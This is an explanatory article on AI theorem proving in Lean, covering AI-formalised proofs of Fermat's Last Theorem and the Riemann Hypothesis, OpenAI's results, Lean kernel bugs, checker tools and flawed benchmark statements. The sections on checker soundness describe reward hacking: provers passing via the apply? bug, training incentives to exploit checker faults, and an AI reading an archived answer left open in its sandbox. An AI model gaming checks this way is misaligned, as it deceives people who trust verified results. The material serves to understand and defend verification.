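Later that year, Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem with much less human planning. It is enough to prove that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution when n is 4 or an odd prime p, because a solution for exponent 15, say, would give one for exponent 5: a¹⁵ is (a³)⁵. Fermat himself proved the case n = 4. For the primes, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* outlines the main argument, which goes roughly like this:

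1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. From this solution one can write down the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain set of symmetries attached to the curve, its "mod p representation", doesn't break into simpler pieces.
3. Andrew Wiles's argument, completed with Richard Taylor, shows that the curve is modular. This means that its arithmetic matches that of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
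4. Ken Ribet's theorem then implies that the same representation also comes from a modular form of a very simple type, a cusp form of weight 2 and level 2. There are no such forms, so the solution can't exist.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, compiled and checked Claude's code himself. He confirms in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof is complete. The main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean proof by other people covers the smaller odd primes, since it applies to all "regular" odd primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

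The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, with no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* adds that a comparison tool matched the proof's final statement to the one already in Mathlib. But Claude proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that the argument needs. The code also isn't in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept, and according to Buzzard it takes nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib to compile on a machine with 96 cores.

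#### How much help did Claude have?

Claude had a detailed written proof to follow, a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. It also had Mathlib, and 106 files in its Lean proof are adapted from Buzzard's project and the earlier proof for regular primes. The only Lean that people wrote for the proof was the one-line statement of the theorem. Their only mathematical guidance was occasional remarks on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

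The software around the model mattered a good deal. In the first attempts, Claude's agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, the platform from Columbia University, which keeps a graph of every statement and what it depends on. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next, and they could search ordinary-language descriptions of existing theorems to avoid proving the same result twice.

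Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. The agents also corrected the plan. On the fourth day, Claude noticed that a lemma another agent had marked as a few days' work depended on Ribet's theorem, which was listed in the plan as months of work. Benchmark scores don't measure this kind of work, which is closer to running a project than to solving a competition problem.

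The run used about six billion output tokens from a general-purpose research model. That is roughly 570 tokens per line of Lean, excluding generated boilerplate, so most of what the agents wrote probably never entered the proof. Anthropic doesn't say how much the run cost. Buzzard, who received £1 million for a five-year project, wonders whether Anthropic spent more.

#### Was this a five-year project in 11 days?

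In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* (2026), de Moura says that Buzzard had a five-year project and laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help, and that AI did the job in 11 days a few months later.

According to Buzzard, he had promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Claude went much further by proving everything. But he had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. Claude did neither, and formalised the older proof instead of the modern one.

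Buzzard also says mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem itself from the work. He was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct, and as he understands it, the Lean version adds nothing to the early literature. He is more interested in what comes next, because if AI agents can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, they can check new papers as they appear and expose results that rest on something merely "known to the experts".

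Smaller projects already cost much less. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Erdős problems

A formalisation can be impressive without containing a new mathematical idea. To test whether their systems can produce new ideas, many AI developers have turned to the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. These problems are short to state and cover many fields, which makes them convenient to give to a prover.

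AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of these problems with Lean proofs. Its developers then tried a much simpler agent on the same nine, and it solved them all, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. This agrees with the earlier result that a cheap general model in a simple loop could match AlphaProof on research conjectures. But because the full system had already solved these nine, the test doesn't show how many problems the simple agent would have solved from the whole list.

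A count of solved Erdős problems is also a poor guide to their difficulty. Some have resisted serious effort for decades, while others have had little attention. The famous unit-distance problem, from 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. One result like that is better evidence of mathematical ability than many solutions to problems nobody had pursued.

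### OpenAI's ten results

Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It says that each result resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. One result gives new upper bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalised each one in Lean.

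The formal proofs make the release easier to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the repository lists twelve main theorems and the axioms each one uses. To see what Lean has verified, a reader can study twelve formal statements (and any definitions they introduce) instead of 249 pages of argument. The repository's review status is "agent-reviewed", so at that point only AI systems had reviewed it.

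Lean doesn't check whether an idea is new. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. The proofs can still be correct, but the model had more to build on than the announcement suggested.

The cost of the solutions is also unclear. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the total number of tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. This seems to mean $2,000 for all ten, but Willison (2026) takes it as the cost of each. He also notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success.

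### The October catalogue

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof of the previous month. The manuscripts contain fewer than 722 discoveries. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, they form 372 families, and one family can hold several proofs of the same result or consequences of it.

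This time OpenAI gave some idea of how often the model failed. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of those problems, the success rate is about 9%. That rate would be remarkable for open problems, but it depends heavily on which ones OpenAI chose. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can interpret the 9% rate.

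The model seems to have needed little guidance. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, while the Navier–Stokes proof took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, not counting failed attempts. If a failed attempt took as much computing as a successful one, the total for each family would be closer to 32 hours.

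#### How much has anyone checked?

About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof at release. The rest rested on written proofs alone, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of these could contain errors. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs, but Infobae still gave the same figure at the end of November, so either progress was slow or the figure was out of date.

Readers soon found errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three within 24 hours, after someone spotted a sign error in a proof. OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct arguments or clarify conditions. These 17 are a small share of the 722, but they include only manuscripts with mistakes that people had found by then. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.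 He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

A Lean proof doesn't mean that a person has reviewed the result. Kang and Kim note that the catalogue of formal proofs lists its review status as "unchecked". One of its entries states that Riemann's zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis would imply this, but mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in any such strip of fixed width. Specialists will want to read the formal statement and its definitions very carefully because the claim is so large. OpenAI lists this result as one of two exceptions to its usual procedure, so it isn't a good guide to what the model does with one prompt.

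The written versions vary in quality. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. These are impressions from a few readers of a very large collection, so they don't support a general verdict.

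OpenAI announced more results on 26 October, but it's unclear how many of them Lean has checked. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* lists a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which concerns solutions of the wave equation, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which certain computing problems have no fast algorithm. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the first as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which local smoothing implies. OpenAI published both arguments but held back a third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists will decide when to release it and first wants to be convinced that it is correct.

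## Can Lean be made to accept a false proof?

Lean has accepted false proofs several times. Some got through because of careless scripts around Lean, and others because of bugs in the kernel itself. Anyone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it is trusting up to five things:

- the kernel, which checks the finished proof
- the axioms that the proof uses
- the compiler, if the proof uses a tactic called `native_decide`
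- the rest of the Lean program, which runs alongside the kernel and can interfere with it
- the harness, a script that runs Lean on a submission and turns the output into "solved" or "not solved"

People have found faults in all five.

### The front end and the harness

The best-documented case involves `apply?`, an interactive tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal, suggests it to the user, and leaves a `sorry` in the gap. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that, under certain conditions, caused the tactic to report success without a warning and the theorem to skip the kernel's normal check. A harness that checked only for errors and warnings would mark the problem as solved.

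At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, relied on this bug. DeepSeek's developers reported the problem themselves. Lean's developers have fixed it, but people still use old versions because many benchmarks and training sets only work with the version they were written for.

Using Lean 4.15.0, Vamshi and Yang counted the proofs that compiled but depended on `sorryAx`. With 32 attempts at each PutnamBench problem, they discarded 4 proofs that DeepSeek's smaller model had found by independent attempts and 11 that it had found with their tree search. With 128 attempts, the figures were 8 and 19. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved fewer than 40 problems with 128 attempts, with or without the search, so errors on this scale could easily reorder a leaderboard. The search may lead the model to the bug more often because it puts more effort into branches where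 attempts compile, but Vamshi and Yang don't claim this, and the counts alone aren't enough to establish it.

A submission can also prove the wrong theorem under the right name, for instance by defining "even" to cover every number. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) lists restated theorems, `sorry` and unsound axioms among the common failures in AI-generated proofs. Compiling the file catches none of these. To catch a restated theorem, the harness has to keep its own copy of the statement and compare it with the submitted one.

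A result can be misleading even when every proof is valid. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026), language models designed spacecraft controllers, and Lean checked proofs that the best designs behaved as required. The AI running one of the searches read an archived answer that its sandbox had left accessible. The final design had a correct proof, but the run was no longer good evidence that the model could find such a design itself.

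### How training rewards a faulty check

Training can make a model regularly exploit a checker fault that it first triggered by accident. Suppose that 1 attempt in 10,000 is a real proof of some hard statement, while 1 in 1,000 is a fake proof that happens to trigger a fault in the checker and is accepted. Both earn a reward of 1, so about 10 of every 11 rewarded attempts are fake. Expert iteration would add the fake proofs to the training data along with the real ones, and a policy-gradient update would make both more likely.

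The incentive is strongest on hard problems. Let q be the chance that an attempt triggers the fault, and p the chance that any other attempt succeeds honestly. The expected reward is

> J = q + (1 − q)p

so a small increase in q raises the expected reward by 1 − p times that increase. If the model can already prove the statement 90% of the time, cheating adds little. If it almost never succeeds, cheating is nearly the only way to earn anything. A trick is also easier to reuse than a proof. A proof of one theorem rarely proves another, but a fault in the checker may work on many statements.

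Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. This seems too strong for the training methods described earlier, because a model gets no reward for a fault that none of its attempts triggers. A model could easily stumble on the `apply?` bug, since `apply?` is an ordinary tactic, but most kernel bugs require a strange construction that nobody would write by accident. However, a general model that can read Lean's source code and test its ideas can search for bugs deliberately, and such models have already helped people find kernel bugs.

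### Axioms and compiled code

The simplest way to make Lean accept a false statement is to add it as an axiom and cite it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found unsound axioms among the defects in the five benchmarks they audited. They recommend that a harness forbid axioms in the problem files and in anything those files import.

Proofs that use `native_decide` rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Some proofs require a long calculation, such as checking a property for every number up to a million. With the ordinary `decide` tactic, the kernel does the calculation, which can be very slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and uses an extra axiom to treat the answer as proved. Lean also lets programmers tell the compiler to run a faster function in place of the one the logic describes, without requiring a proof that the two agree.

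Both compiler bugs and mismatched functions have led to proofs of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof and from which any statement follows. This kind of failure is easy to spot because `#print axioms` shows the extra axiom. Harnesses can reject any proof that uses the axiom, but this also rejects some valid proofs that need heavy calculation.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

A bug in the kernel is more serious, because a false proof may then use no suspicious axioms. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the second half of 2026.

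Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. An attacker could use it only through a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), such a program could already get a bad proof accepted by cruder methods, so the bug added no new danger. Those other methods are still a concern for Lean's normal mode of operation. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking one Lean library, had already warned that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the library could spoil the verification.

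The second bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that was produced with AI assistance and did not use `sorry`. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. According to the developers' post-mortem, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of `False` on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

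The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. Lean users define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The definition is nested when the new type appears inside another one, as in a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the nested part with an auxiliary type before checking the definition. It failed to check some of the parts it had replaced, so it could accept an ill-formed expression. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected.

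Further fixes followed. One involved the rule that all proofs of the same proposition count as equal. A proof that "there exists a k such that..." contains a particular k, but Lean must not let anyone extract it. Otherwise, since proofs using k = 2 and k = 3 count as equal, extracting the number from each would give 2 = 3. According to Lean's release notes, the kernel sometimes failed to recognise that something was a proposition and skipped this safeguard. Another fix corrected a bug in the kernel's record of expressions it had already found to be equal.

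These bugs don't seem to have affected any published theorem. Mathlib, at least, has passed a re-check. In a copy of the Lean Kernel Arena from late November 2026, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel accepts the whole library, as do about two dozen other checkers, some of which are variants of each other.

### Stricter ways to check a proof

An axiom audit is the easiest defence. Jain and colleagues, for example, accepted a proof only if it used nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This catches `sorryAx`, added axioms and `native_decide`, but not a theorem that a malicious program has inserted into Lean's records without sending it through the kernel.

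Guarding against a false proof requires replaying it, which means starting from a clean environment and sending every declaration through the kernel. The tool lean4checker does this with a compiled Lean file. Another tool, SafeVerify, also compares the submission with a reference file to check that it proves the required theorems. PutnamBench's leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions, according to Lean's package index.

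Lean's developers now recommend Comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. It takes the statement from a trusted file, permits only a short list of axioms, and re-checks the proof in a sandbox. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator doesn't address the `apply?` bug. This seems to conflict with Xin and colleagues' description of the tool, since a full re-check should expose a proof that the kernel never checked or that depends on `sorryAx`.

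Comparator's main drawback is speed. Xin and colleagues timed it on 1,000 real requests to AXLE, a proof-checking service run by Axiom Math. AXLE's own check typically took less than a second, about 10 times faster than SafeVerify and 99 times faster than Comparator. It saves time by assuming that the kernel has already checked everything in Lean's environment. Xin and colleagues say this assumption rarely causes problems with AI-generated proofs, but Axiom Math built AXLE, and a model under pressure to find loopholes may not behave like today's typical user.

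The difference in speed matters a lot during training. If the fast check took half a second per attempt, it would need a little over an hour of computing for a round of 8,192 attempts, while Comparator would need almost five days. But a developer could run the fast check on every attempt and Comparator only on those that pass. If 1 attempt in 100 passed, Comparator would add about an hour.

### Does it help to use several checkers?

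Even Comparator relies on Lean's kernel by default, so it would have accepted a proof that used the nested-type bug. An independent checker is separate software that rechecks the exported proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for having several checkers, that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

The bugs of 2026 partly support this. The checker nanoda, written in Rust, didn't have the nested-type bug, but it did accept the false proof that got around the safeguard on propositions. Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected that proof. Kumar also showed that one proof could exploit both the nested-type bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had only recently fixed, according to Lean (2026). Separate checkers therefore protect well against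 accidents, but less well against a person or model that looks for a bug in each.

A checker also has to reject invalid proofs to be useful. The Lean Kernel Arena lists 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, and tests them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the checkers accept at least one of these proofs. The official kernel rejects all 97, but it may still have bugs. Kang and Kim point out that no finite list of tests can establish that a program is safe, because safety is a claim about every possible input. This applies to proof checkers too, and the alternative to testing is to prove that the checker works.

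### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities quoted by Mint (2026). If these proofs are right, they rule out whole classes of bugs that testing might miss. They still leave several things to trust:

- The proof concerns a mathematical description of Lean's logic, and someone has to judge whether the description is accurate.
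- The logic has to be consistent, which Lean can't prove about itself without stronger assumptions.
- Some checker had to check the correctness proof. If it was Lean's own kernel, a kernel bug could have let a mistake through, so it helps to run other checkers on the same proof.
- A compiler has to turn the checker's code into a working program, and the hardware has to run it correctly.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the checker accepts valid proofs. A checker that rejected everything would satisfy it but be useless. In the Arena, con-leche accepted 144 of 150 valid proofs and declined to judge the other six. It also declined to judge 3 of the 97 invalid ones, and gave no wrong answers. For a very important claim, an occasional refusal to judge seems acceptable.

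### The Riemann Hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis using an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the primes stray from their average distribution. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

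Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as a Lean library with a four-page note instead of a paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the library at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to his note, serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several existing methods. He set the direction, but by the end Claude's mathematics had outpaced his own, and the proof uses techniques that he doesn't fully understand. Mathematicians normally test a proof by questioning its author, but that would have been of limited use here, so confidence in the proof depended almost entirely on the Lean code.

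#### How did the community check it in a day?

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying both the formal statement and the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it, as did the Mathlib Initiative. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists the four points they had checked:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib already contained one, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described more than a year earlier, so Alpöge couldn't have tailored it to his proof.
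2. The code compiles. Dozens of people rebuilt it without errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Apart from Alpöge's own files, it depends directly only on Mathlib.
3. The theorem in the library matches Mathlib's statement. Two independent comparison tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron. They worked from an export that contains no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere.

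Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full export in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean accepted every file, though five passed only after he raised the limit on the number of calculation steps.

A few checks took longer than the certification. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that on 22 November, the official kernel was still checking the complete export, and an end-to-end check was also unfinished. The joint statement had already listed the official kernel among the checkers used, presumably because it checks each file during compilation. None of the finished checks had found an error.

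This is strong evidence that the proof is valid. An invalid proof would have to exploit flaws in Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean at once, and also get past con-leche and con-ron despite their correctness proofs. Two checkers wrongly accepted Kumar's AI-assisted Collatz file, so such a failure is conceivable. But that file relied on two known kinds of bug, and the developers had fixed both by the time Alpöge released his proof.

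The joint certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library also contains a claimed proof of the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... Sutherland's checks include these theorems, and the comparison tools matched all five main theorems to their intended statements. The library doesn't cover some broader families of L-functions.

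#### Will Alpöge get the million dollars?

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its website still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November. Under its rules, the institute will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted the result.

Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called Alpöge's release "an announcement of historic significance". But he told BBC News that the prize's rules predate AI and that the institute hadn't decided whether to award it to Alpöge, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Any award would also have to wait until formal verification was complete.

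The mathematicians quoted there worry more about understanding the proof than about whether it is correct. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited that the problem was solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and said nobody fully understands it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods. As of December, no journal had published a complete readable account, so the institute's two-year wait apparently hasn't begun.

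## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It doesn't receive the original written problem, so it can't check whether the formal statement matches it. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) warn in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, an introduction for engineers, that a valid proof may therefore verify something other than the intended claim. Someone has to judge separately whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says what the mathematician meant.

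### Common errors

Many errors come from default values. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of its type, so division needs some answer even when the divisor is zero. According to Loeffler and Stoll, restricting functions to the inputs where they make sense is inconvenient in formal proofs, so libraries fill the gaps with "junk values". The usual choice is 0:

| Expression | Value in Lean |
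|---|---|
| 2 − 3, for natural numbers | 0 |
| 7 / 2, for natural numbers | 3 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 |
| √(−1), for real numbers | 0 |
| Inverse of a matrix that has no inverse | 0 |
| Integral of a function that isn't integrable | 0 |

Lean proves the first and third of these in a line each:

```lean
example : (2 - 3 : Nat) = 0 := rfl
example : (1 / 0 : ℝ) = 0 := div_zero 1
```

These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent. The theorem that (a / b) × b = a requires b ≠ 0, so nobody can use 1 / 0 = 0 to prove that 1 = 0. But a statement written in familiar notation can mean something different from what a reader expects.

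In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, which can change what a statement means. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, and N contains only 5, 10, 17 and so on. M still contains 2, so the claim that N contains M is false in the Lean version.

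In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent translated into Lean a textbook claim that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The claim was meant only for invertible matrices, but the translation left that out. Lean defines the inverse of the zero matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation without containing the identity.

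If the hypotheses contradict each other, every conclusion follows:

```lean
theorem anything (x : Int) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) : x = 37 := by omega
```

A theorem that assumes a number is both negative and positive is true but worthless, because no such number exists. Real cases are harder to spot. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench involved a repeating word with minimal period N, and the Lean version expressed this as "no number below N is a period". But shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 is a period below N and the hypotheses were impossible to satisfy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model's proof that derives a contradiction from them and ignores the rest of the problem.

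A missing condition can make a statement false or far too easy to prove. In another CombiBench problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is marked, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 midpoints. The first Lean version didn't require the points to be different, and if all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint. In the benchmark ProofNet, one exercise is to prove that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version lets p be any number, so p = 1 works trivially.

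The order of quantifiers matters too:

```lean
example : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n < m :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_succ_self n⟩
example : ¬ ∃ m : Nat, ∀ n : Nat, n < m :=
  fun ⟨m, h⟩ => Nat.lt_irrefl m (h m)
```

The first line of code states that every number has a larger one. Swapping "for all" and "there exists" gives the claim that some number is larger than all numbers, which the second example disproves. Zhang and colleagues found a subtler quantifier error in a theorem about complex functions. The original required a function to send every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point. The translation required only that, for every loop, some shrinkable loop exists, but not that the function sends the first loop to the second. A loop that stays at one point always satisfies this, so the condition had no effect.

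### Reading the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is only a few lines long. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* quotes it, and here it is with a comment on each part:

```lean
∀ (s : ℂ),                         -- for every complex number s,
  riemannZeta s = 0 →              -- if s is a zero of the zeta function,
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- isn't −2, −4, −6 and so on,
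  s ≠ 1 →                          -- and isn't 1,
  s.re = 1 / 2                     -- then the real part of s is one half
```

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the `+ 1` makes the list of excluded zeros begin at −2. The condition `s ≠ 1` rules out the one point where the zeta function has no mathematical value. In the last line, both sides are real numbers, so 1 / 2 has its usual value. With natural numbers, Lean would round it down to 0.

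This is the Riemann Hypothesis if `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Mathlib's definition is hard to read because it starts from an integral of another function, but a reader can skip it and rely on two theorems listed in Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function*. The first is that `riemannZeta s` equals the sum of 1/nˢ over whole numbers n whenever s has real part greater than 1, and the second is that the function is differentiable everywhere except possibly at s = 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, the zeta function is the only function on the plane without that point that has both properties.

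The reader still has to check that "sum", "power" and "differentiable" mean the usual things. The first theorem also relies on a default value, because its sum starts at n = 0, where the term 1/0ˢ is normally undefined. Lean sets this term to 0, so it doesn't change the sum. Mathlib also provides a version that starts at n = 1 for readers who would rather not rely on the default.

#### The missing s ≠ 1

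When Loeffler first announced the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, it lacked the clause `s ≠ 1`. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem on Twitter. Lean assigns some value to `riemannZeta 1`, and nobody knew what it was. If it had been 0, s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been trivially false.

Nobody had chosen the value at s = 1 deliberately. The construction includes the term 1/(1 − s), which Lean evaluates as 0 at s = 1, leaving (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Loeffler and Stoll found this through what they call a lengthy and delicate computation. The value is about −0.98, and because it isn't zero, the first version happened to be equivalent to the correct one.

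A formal version of a related conjecture, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, would be easy to disprove with Mathlib's definitions, so Google DeepMind deliberately leaves it out of its collection of formal conjectures. The hypothesis concerns Dedekind zeta functions, which Mathlib defines only by an infinite sum. Lean gives a sum the value 0 where it fails to converge, so the functions would have many false zeros.

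#### Why the date matters

Loeffler and Stoll's article appeared in 2025, well before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to the proof. Specialists also had more than a year to look for mistakes, and the episode with s = 1 shows that this kind of public reading can find them.

A formal statement with an early date can still contain a mistake that everyone has overlooked. Loeffler and Stoll warn in the same article that an AI system might "prove" or "disprove" a conjecture by exploiting such a mistake in an uninteresting corner case. This has happened with an easier problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Harmonic's Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

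### How many benchmark statements are wrong?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit, published in June 2026, covered five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several exist in competing versions, so the audit examined 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total, many of which appear more than once.

Most of the work was automatic. Some checkers look for risky expressions, such as a − b with natural numbers, then try to prove the condition that makes the expression safe, here b ≤ a, and issue a warning if they fail. Others try small values in search of a counterexample, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. If they succeed, the fault is proven, because Lean can verify the result.

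| Version | Problems | All findings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected by people | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, an early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The 13 versions had 4,833 findings and 398 proven faults in total. ProverBench's figure is high because 199 of its 208 faults are axioms in the problem files, which belong with the loopholes described earlier. Without them, ProverBench has roughly 3 proven faults per 100 problems, about the same as FormalMath.

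The true error rate is probably higher, since no automatic checker can detect when a true statement is the wrong theorem. The warnings are harder to interpret. The auditors examined 55 of ProverBench's warnings by hand and found 42 real problems and 13 false alarms, but that is a small sample from one benchmark.

Some problems were wrong before anyone translated them into Lean. A ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left side of the solution should be u + x√3. The Lean version also omits the definition of u.

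To measure how the faults affect scores, the auditors then tested two provers on 20 problems with proven faults. Neither prover solved any. After the auditors corrected the statements, the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. These faults had been lowering scores by adding impossible problems. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and provers did worse on ProofNet after people had repaired it. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so their effects on the total score may partly cancel.

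### How accurately can AI systems translate statements?

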